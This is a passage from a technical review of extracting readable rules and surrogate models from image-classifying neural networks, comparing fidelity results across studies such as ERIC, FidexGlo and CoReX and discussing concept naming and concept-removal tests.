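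The black-box tree agreed with the network on about 70% of the images the network classified correctly and 60% of those it misclassified, so it learned something specific to the network despite its low fidelity. A fidelity of 67% on this task is better evidence of imitation than 95% would be on Frosst and Hinton's task, where an independent tree also reaches 95%.

### What limits the comparison

The networks in this experiment were much simpler than the ones people usually want to explain. They had two convolutional layers with eight filters each, and their units could output only two values so that Burkhardt and colleagues could translate the networks into logic. An accuracy of 91% on a balanced two-way digit task is poor for a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues' network classified all ten digits with 99.25% accuracy.

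Burkhardt and colleagues also reduced the images to black and white by dithering, which replaces grey areas with patterns of black and white dots whose density matches the brightness. A medium grey area becomes roughly a checkerboard, and whether a given pixel in it is white depends on rounding errors carried over from its neighbours. A literal about that pixel then contains hardly any information about the picture, while averaging a few neighbouring pixels recovers the grey. Dithering may therefore have made the black-box learner's task unnecessarily hard for photographs. Seven dithering methods made no significant difference to the network's performance, but Burkhardt and colleagues still suspect that dithering partly caused the poor results on CIFAR-10.

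The black-box learners labelled only existing images, so the experiment compares access to the layers with the weakest form of pedagogical extraction, which is relabelling the training data. TREPAN, which also queries the network on newly generated examples and uses M-of-N tests, might have narrowed the gap.

### The part of the behaviour that matters

A surrogate can be faithful overall and still miss what makes the network better than a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied this using linear surrogates, rather than rules, for networks that predict a number. He measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

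On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's predictions matched the network's with an R² of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the small part that made the network predict better than ordinary linear regression. The surrogate itself predicts worse than linear regression, so reading it would not show why the network predicts so well.

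The surrogate's deficit of 0.11 is surprisingly large. If all three models had been fitted and scored on the same rows, it would imply that a simple linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error. The exact figure may therefore be unreliable, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

The same thing can happen with images. Frosst and Hinton's network was 4.76 percentage points more accurate than the soft tree trained without it. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 5% of images, which could include all the images that account for that difference. The surrogate would then describe well how the network handles easy digits, which a tree could have classified without the network's help.

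Fidelity also depends on which inputs the test includes. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 on the middle range but only 0.29 in the low-income areas. In the high-income areas it was still about 0.65, but there the surrogate predicted prices better than the network, whereas in the middle range it had been clearly worse. The fidelity score did not reflect this change, because the surrogate still matched the network's predictions about as closely, even though the network had become unreliable.

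### Images or depth

Deep networks that don't take images provide a rough check on why rules reproduce image classifiers less faithfully. If rules imitate those networks well, the lost fidelity on image classifiers probably comes from the images. If not, some of it may come from the complexity of what deep networks compute.

The distillation experiments included such cases. The network and the tree disagree on at least as large a share of inputs as the gap between their accuracies.

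| Problem | Surrogate | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Soft tree, depth 8 | 99.21% | 96.76% | 2.5 points |
| Letters, described by numerical attributes | Soft tree, depth 9 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 14.9 points |
| Digits (MNIST) | Ordinary tree, depth 10 | 99.25% | 86.55% | 12.7 points |
| Connect 4 | Ordinary tree, depth 10 | 86.62% | 73.42% | 13.2 points |
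| Digits (MNIST) | Ordinary tree, no limit | 99.25% | 88.28% | 11.0 points |
| Connect 4 | Ordinary tree, no limit | 83.22% | 79.06% | 4.2 points |

The first two rows are from Frosst and Hinton, and the rest are from Liu and colleagues. The letters are given as a table of measurements instead of pixels, and the soft tree trained on them imitated an ensemble of networks. It lost far more on the letters than on images of digits, so a large loss can occur without pixels.

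Connect 4 has 42 inputs, one per square, and the network had three dense hidden layers and no convolutional ones. At depth ten, the ordinary tree lost about as much as it did on the digits. Without a depth limit, it recovered most of the loss on Connect 4 but very little on the digits. This suggests that the depth limit was the main obstacle on Connect 4, while something else limited the tree on images. The comparison is loose because the two Connect 4 rows involve different networks, and because always answering "win" would be right on about 66% of the games.

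The squares of a board also keep their meaning from one game to the next, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Frosst and Hinton learned from the first filter of a soft tree for Connect 4 that the tree separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre, a distinction that a player could check.

### Local surrogates for deeper networks

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, March 2026) varied the depth of the network directly. It tested three surrogates that, like LIME's, only have to match a network near one input: a linear model, an ordinary tree, and a "neural decision tree", which is an ordinary tree fine-tuned after its hard splits are replaced by smooth ones. The network had four hidden layers, with 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The table gives fidelity as R² on randomly altered versions of each input.

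| Data set | Inputs | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Californian house prices | 8 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
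| House prices in Ames | 80 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The digits are images of 64 pixels, which the network received as a plain list of numbers. Ordinary trees imitated the network poorly on the digits, but they did even worse on wine, which has only 13 inputs. On the Ames data, which has the most inputs, the linear model did very well and the tree did not. In this table, the number of inputs is a poor predictor of fidelity, and whether the surrogate's form suits the function seems to matter more.

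In a second experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers one at a time. They report that the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers, and that the ordinary tree's fidelity levelled off or dropped after two or three. Their own method, the neural decision tree, performed best as layers were added. These results suggest that a pedagogical method's surrogate may become less faithful as the network gets deeper, even though the method itself runs unchanged.

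The evidence for an effect of depth is fairly weak. Each added layer also gave the network more units, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos show the results only as curves, which don't agree well with their main table, where the linear surrogate for a network with four hidden layers never falls below 0.24. They also tested no convolutional networks. A surrogate for the whole input space is harder to fit than one for a small neighbourhood, so global rules could lose more fidelity than these figures indicate.

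On MNIST digits, the type of test in the tree affected accuracy more than the network did. Trained without a network, Frosst and Hinton's soft tree reached 94.45%, while Liu and colleagues' ordinary tree reached 87.4% with no limit on its depth. Training on a network's outputs raised these figures by 2.3 and 0.9 points respectively. The soft tree's lead is probably due partly to training all its nodes together, but its nodes can also weigh every pixel at once, which makes them unreadable as rules.

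## Rules over internal features and named concepts

A literal such as "there is a crowd" might be both informative and readable, which a literal about one pixel seldom is. The extractor could get this literal from a filter inside the network that responds to crowds, but it would then no longer treat the network as a black box. A separate crowd detector would avoid this, but the reader would have to trust the detector.

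### Filters as literals

Townsend and colleagues built the rules of ERIC from the network's own filters. They tested it on VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 filters. ERIC works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature map that each filter produces, after pooling if a pooling layer follows.
2. Add up the absolute values in each map. A filter counts as "on" for an image if this total exceeds the filter's average total over the training images.
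3. Fit a decision tree, much like C4.5, that predicts the network's label from which filters are on and off. Each path through the tree becomes a rule.
4. To cover more layers, fit further trees that predict each filter's state from the states of the filters one layer below.
5. Look at the ten training images with the largest totals for a filter and name the filter by hand.

For a new image, the network computes the feature maps up to the chosen layer and the rules do the rest.

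Adding up a filter's map gives about the same total wherever in the picture the filter responds, so one literal can stand for a crowd anywhere in the picture. But the total discards information, since one response of strength 40 and forty responses of strength 1 have the same total.

Townsend and colleagues chose five kinds of road scene and trained a separate network on each of the ten possible sets of three. The table shows the accuracy of the networks and of the rules extracted from the last convolutional layer for five of the ten sets, including those with the smallest and largest losses in accuracy.

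| Road scenes | Network, training | Rules, training | Network, test | Rules, test | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, highway | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 96.9% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 31 |
| Desert, forest, street | 99.0% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 99.6% | 78.7% | 93.3% | 76.1% | 34 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 97.9% | 73.4% | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 |

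All ten rule sets are small enough to read, with 25 to 36 rules each and a little over five literals per rule. The loss of test accuracy ranges from 0.1 to 21.3 points and averages 9.5.

The rules disagree with the network on at least a tenth of the training images, since the network is right on 95% of them and the rules on 85%. On the test images, the rules lose only 0.1 points of accuracy, but the two accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 62.9% to 99.9%. Townsend and colleagues measured fidelity but show it only in graphs of averages.

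The rules explain some of the network's behaviour. One gives the label "street" if there is a crowd and no grass, and another gives "desert road" if there is grass and none of three tree filters is on. The second rule is a poor definition of a desert, but the network had seen only deserts, forests and streets. It also explains why the network labelled a forest road with few trees and a grassy edge as a desert road, a mistake the rules reproduced.

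Townsend and colleagues call ERIC partly pedagogical because it treats the layers it does not decompose as black boxes. When it uses only the last convolutional layer, the tree learner receives 512 on-off values and the network's labels, as a pedagogical method would if the network consisted only of the layers after that one. The resulting rules do not explain how the 13 convolutional layers turn pixels into the concept "crowd". When Townsend and colleagues extended the rules down towards the eighth layer, accuracy fell and the total size of the rules grew exponentially. This agrees with Odense and d'Avila Garcez's finding that compact rules exist at the softmax layer but seldom in earlier layers.

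### Pixels with no limit on the number of rules

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, kept pixels as the literals in their rules. They object to concepts because someone has to define them in advance, whereas rules about pixels need no prior knowledge. Their method comes very close to pedagogical extraction from deep convolutional networks.

One method first adds a layer directly after the input. This layer rescales each pixel and rounds the result to one of a fixed number of levels, so the network's label can change only where a pixel crosses a known threshold. A 64×64-pixel image with 255 steps per pixel has 1,044,480 such thresholds.

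The Fidex algorithm then explains the network's label for a single training image. It starts with an empty rule and adds whichever threshold condition most increases the rule's fidelity to the network on the training images. It stops at 100% fidelity or after 20 steps. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image, ranks the resulting rules by how many images each covers, and works down the list until the rules cover the whole training set. Fidex ignores a random 80% to 95% of the pixels and thresholds at each step to save time, but one extraction still took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

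The rule learner uses the thresholds and the network's labels but none of the trained weights. The method would be pedagogical if the rounding layer did not have to be part of the network. That requirement seems avoidable, because pixels in ordinary greyscale images have only 256 possible values. An extractor could place its thresholds between those values and leave the network unmodified.

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tried to get more meaningful literals from the same rule learner. They cut each image into overlapping patches, usually of 7×7 pixels, and trained a small network to predict the class of the whole image from one patch and its location. An MNIST image has 484 such patches, each with ten class probabilities, which gives 4,840 new inputs. They then trained a second network, which includes a VGG16, on these probabilities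 and the 784 pixels, and extracted rules from it. A literal can now require, for example, that the small network's probability for the class 9 be at least 60% for the patch at a certain location.

The table shows both methods' results on test images. The faces task is to tell happy faces from all others, and the cracks task is to detect cracks in photographs of buildings.

| Data set | Literals | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Literals per rule |
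|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 99.47% | 96.40% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | pixels and patches | 99.61% | 99.05% | 1,825 | 3.2 |
| Faces | pixels | 90.81% | 93.06% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Faces | pixels and patches | 92.46% | 91.49% | 7,277 | 3.8 |
| Cracks | pixels | 99.86% | 99.30% | 1,104 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels and patches | 92.65% | 76.55% | 22,233 | 4.0 |

Rules about single pixels can therefore imitate a deep network on digits far better than Liu and colleagues' trees did, but this takes about six thousand rules. Depth made no visible difference, as a network with only two convolutional layers gave a fidelity of 96.43% and 6,082 rules, almost the same as VGG.

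The fidelity figures are somewhat inflated. When the rules that apply to an image disagree, FidexGlo keeps those that match the network's label and discards the others, so resolving conflicts between rules requires the network's own output. Boutay and colleagues also count an image as agreement when no rule applies to it. This makes little difference on MNIST, where it affects 2% of the test images, but on CIFAR-10 it affects 24%. Among the CIFAR-10 images covered by at least one rule, fidelity is about 69%.

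Patches helped on the digits but not on the faces, where the rule set grew and fidelity fell slightly. The comparison is only rough, because the two methods explain different networks and the patch results come from a single run. On CIFAR-10, each rule covers on average only about six of the 50,000 training images, so the rule set is close to a list of individual cases. Boutay and colleagues attribute this to objects appearing at many angles, sizes and positions, whereas digits and faces are usually centred.

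The pictures in Bologna and colleagues' paper show the same dependence on alignment. One rule for happy faces has a condition on a pixel that usually falls on the teeth. In a test face at a slightly different angle, that pixel falls on the lower lip.

### Relations between concepts

ERIC's rules cannot express that one thing is above or beside another, because adding up a feature map discards position. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which adds such relations. CoReX works backwards from the class score to calculate how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed, and in which part of the image. It drops filters that contributed little, outlines the region for each remaining filter, and records how the outlines lie relative to one another.

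Aleph, an inductive logic programming system, then searches for rules that separate the images the network put in one class from those it put in another. For teapots and vases, one rule classifies an image as a teapot if it contains a spout to the right of a handle. The rule applies wherever the teapot is in the image, but teapots that face left need a different one.

The rules matched the network's labels on 98.6% to 100% of images in ten experiments with faces, teapots and vases, and tissue samples. These figures probably overstate how well the rules would predict the network's labels for new images. Finzel and colleagues seem to have learned a separate set of rules for the test images, since the rules for one face data set use 44 filters on training images and 31 on test images. Aleph also adds an example to the rule set as a special case when no general rule covers it, so high agreement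 on the images it learned from is almost guaranteed.

The literals also contain information about the network's answer. CoReX calculates each filter's relevance from the class score, and a literal records whether that relevance was positive or negative. Someone with only the photograph could see a spout and a handle, but would have to run the network to find out whether the spout counted in favour of "teapot".

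Finzel and colleagues are among the very few researchers in this field who have shown their explanations to people. Four bird experts ranked four kinds of explanation by how useful they were for telling similar species apart: heat maps, rules in words, the two combined, and official species descriptions. The experts preferred the combined explanations and the official descriptions to heat maps or words alone. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds.

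The experts ranked the official descriptions highly, even though these contain no information about the network. The ranking therefore measured how well an explanation describes birds more than how well it describes the classifier.

### Names from vision-language models

Naming filters by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes a method that takes the images that activate a filter most strongly and finds the best match among 20,000 common English words. *LLEXICORP* (2025) prompts a language model to name the pattern shared by a set of example images with heat maps, and then to explain how that pattern relates to the network's label. In one case, the network had labelled an image "cheeseburger", and the language model named the pattern "French fries" and explained that the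 two often appear together. They do, but this explanation comes from the language model's general knowledge and is not evidence about the network.

A vision-language model can also supply the literals without any access to the classifier. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) has such a model list the visual concepts in each training image, combines them into logical rules, and checks a new image for each concept in a rule. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) has the model find relevant objects and properties in a few labelled images, then searches for a short program over them that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

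Both methods learn from labelled images and are not designed to imitate a classifier. If a convolutional network supplied the labels, either could become a pedagogical extractor with named concepts as literals, without access to the network's internals. *Concept-RuleNet* would need to withhold the class label from the model that lists the concepts. Otherwise, for an image labelled "wolf", the model might list typical features of wolves rather than what is in the picture.

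### Making the network easier to read

ERIC loses information when it reduces each feature map to an on-or-off literal. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training loss that pushes filter outputs towards two values, so that rounding them discards less information. Their rule sets were 53% smaller on average than those of earlier methods and 9% more accurate, and they came within 3% of the accuracy of the convolutional networks.

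Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, are harder to treat this way. They divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that information in a transformer is spread out, whereas the local filters of a convolutional network naturally detect visual concepts.

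In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) therefore replaced the transformer's final classification layer with a "sparse concept layer". They trained it so that few of its units are on for any image and each is clearly on or off. A rule learner then turns these values into a logic program. The rules describe the modified network, so someone who wants to understand a transformer already in use would have to show separately that the two behave alike.

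The methods differ a good deal in what they need beyond the network's inputs and labels.

| Method | Literals | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ERIC | filters | feature maps |
| CoReX | filters and spatial relations | feature maps and weights |
| FidexGlo | pixels | a rounding layer in the network |
| Patch rules | pixels and patch probabilities | a rounding layer and a network trained on patch probabilities |
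| Sparse concept layer | units of the new layer | a new layer, trained inside the network |
| Vision-language model (untested on a classifier's labels) | named concepts | a second model |

### Concepts that are missing or wrongly named

The list of concepts limits how faithful a rule set can be. Suppose the list for the husky classifier contains "pointed ears" and "grey fur" but not "snow", and the network labels 60% of the animals with both features "wolf". A rule that uses only those two concepts must give all these images the same label, so it can agree with the network on at most 60% of them. The low fidelity at least suggests that something is missing from the list.

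In one CoReX example, the network correctly recognised a teapot but the rules did not. The relevance of the "spout" filter for that picture was below the threshold, so the filter was not available as a literal.

Wrong names are harder to notice because they don't affect fidelity, so a rule set with perfect fidelity could still seriously mislead a reader. ERIC's rule for streets tests two filters, identified in the program as LW and SG. Townsend and colleagues named them "crowd" and "grass", but the rule would give exactly the same labels if they had named them "wall" and "sand".

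ERIC's way of choosing names makes such errors likely. The name comes from the ten images with the highest totals, but the literal is true of every image above the average, which may be a large share of the collection. For example, the top ten may mostly show crowds, while the filter may also be on for parked bicycles or shop fronts further down the list. It would be fairer to show people a random sample of all the images that turn the filter on.

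Many filters may not have a single right name. Townsend and colleagues named one filter "TreesMisc" after finding little in common among its images, which included cars, a lake and planks of wood. They acknowledge that ERIC assumes one concept per filter and that this may be false. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes work that gives filters compound names such as "(water or river) and not blue", and other work in which a weighted combination of filters represents a concept better than any single filter. Compound names are more accurate, but a rule with five such literals is long.

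Automatic naming usually still depends on human labels. Boutay and colleagues note that NeSyFOLD, a method related to ERIC that allows several concepts per filter, needs images in which someone has already marked the objects, such as beds in pictures of bedrooms. Vision-language models remove most of the need for this marking but may introduce their own mistakes.

### When the detector is a black box too

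When a rule uses named concepts, part of the explanation lies in the detector that recognises them. One of Boutay and colleagues' rules for trucks requires a patch at the front of the vehicle to look somewhat like a frog. They suggest that the patch classifier responded to brown, grey and blue, but the rule doesn't show this. The classifier is also poor, identifying the right class from a single patch 51% of the time on MNIST and 33% on CIFAR-10. On the faces it scores 75.29%, the same as always predicting "not happy".

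Readers don't need to know how the detector works if they can check that its output is accurate. A doctor can use a rule about blood pressure without understanding the gauge. To check a snow detector, people can mark which of a thousand photographs contain snow and compare their answers with the detector's. Extracting rules from the detector would not help much, since its inputs are pixels and all the earlier difficulties would return.

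Detector errors still add up across a rule. If a detector is right about each concept 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every literal in a four-literal rule right only 81% of the time. The measured fidelity then combines errors in the rules with errors in the detector, which need different fixes.

Some detector errors are more misleading than random ones. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries hidden information about the class. For example, a "has a wheel" detector trained on pictures of cars might give any car a slightly higher score, even when no wheel is visible. A rule based on that score would then imitate the classifier well because the score helps identify cars, whether or not their wheels are visible.

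Mollapour and colleagues tested concept detectors by altering parts of an image and measuring how the score for each concept changed. They compared a model that outlines structures with a vision-language model on retinal photographs, where the concepts include blood vessels and lesions. The outlining model's scores depended more clearly on the right regions, but the vision-language model did better on one of the tests for vessels. Which detector is more reliable depends on the concept, so a rule set that uses several concepts will contain both reliable and unreliable literals.

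### Concepts the network does not use

A concept can be present in the picture, correctly detected and strongly correlated with the label, yet play no part in the network's decision. Looking inside the network does not rule this out. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* reports the objection that a classifier trained to find a concept in a layer's activations may pick up a correlation that the network does not use.

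*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) presents FLUENT, a method whose explanations may not reflect how the network predicts a label. FLUENT trains the network to predict the label and a separate model to predict the concepts. Experts write the rules, for instance that a certain bee has a green head and thorax, and FLUENT selects the rule that best fits the two predictions. The explanation would be the same if the network had recognised the bee by the flower it was sitting on, though the method may still be a good way to justify a label in an expert's vocabulary.

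CoReX allows a user to forbid a concept in the rules, which can hide a fault in the network. In one experiment, a rule for women's faces depended on an artefact at the border of a picture. Finzel and colleagues excluded the artefact and used Aleph to learn new rules, which agreed with the network as well as before on everything except that picture. This shows that quite different rules can fit the same labels. The new rules also look more sensible, although the network has not changed.

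### Switching a concept off

Researchers usually answer these doubts by removing a concept and checking whether the network's output changes. Finzel and colleagues did this inside the network. They first set all the filters that CoReX had judged irrelevant to zero, then did the same to the filters that appear in the rules as well. The table shows how well the network still classified images, as an F-score out of 1.

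| Images | Irrelevant filters off | Filters in the rules off too |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces, test | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, test | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The 31 filters in the rules clearly matter for the scrambled faces, but switching them off made no difference for the teapots and the tissue. Finzel and colleagues read the results as strong but imperfect support for the rules. A useful comparison would be how much the score falls after switching off 31 relevant filters outside the rules, because losing any 31 useful filters might lower it somewhat.

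A network may use a concept even if removing that concept leaves the score unchanged. If either a handle or a spout is enough for the network to classify an image as "teapot", removing only the handle changes nothing, and only removing both would show that either mattered. Setting a filter to zero can also put the network in a state that no real image produces, as can covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle.

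A pedagogical method can run a similar test by editing the input pictures. For example, it can query the network on 500 pictures of wolves in snow, and again with the snow replaced by grass. This takes 1,000 queries and no access to the network's internals. If most of the labels change, the network depends on the snow or on something else the edit changed.

Testing a negated literal means adding a concept to an image instead of hiding one. ERIC's rule for streets, for example, requires a crowd and no grass. Images that meet the second condition have no grass to hide, so the experimenter has to add grass to a street. The grass has to look natural, since otherwise the label might change because of the clumsy edit.
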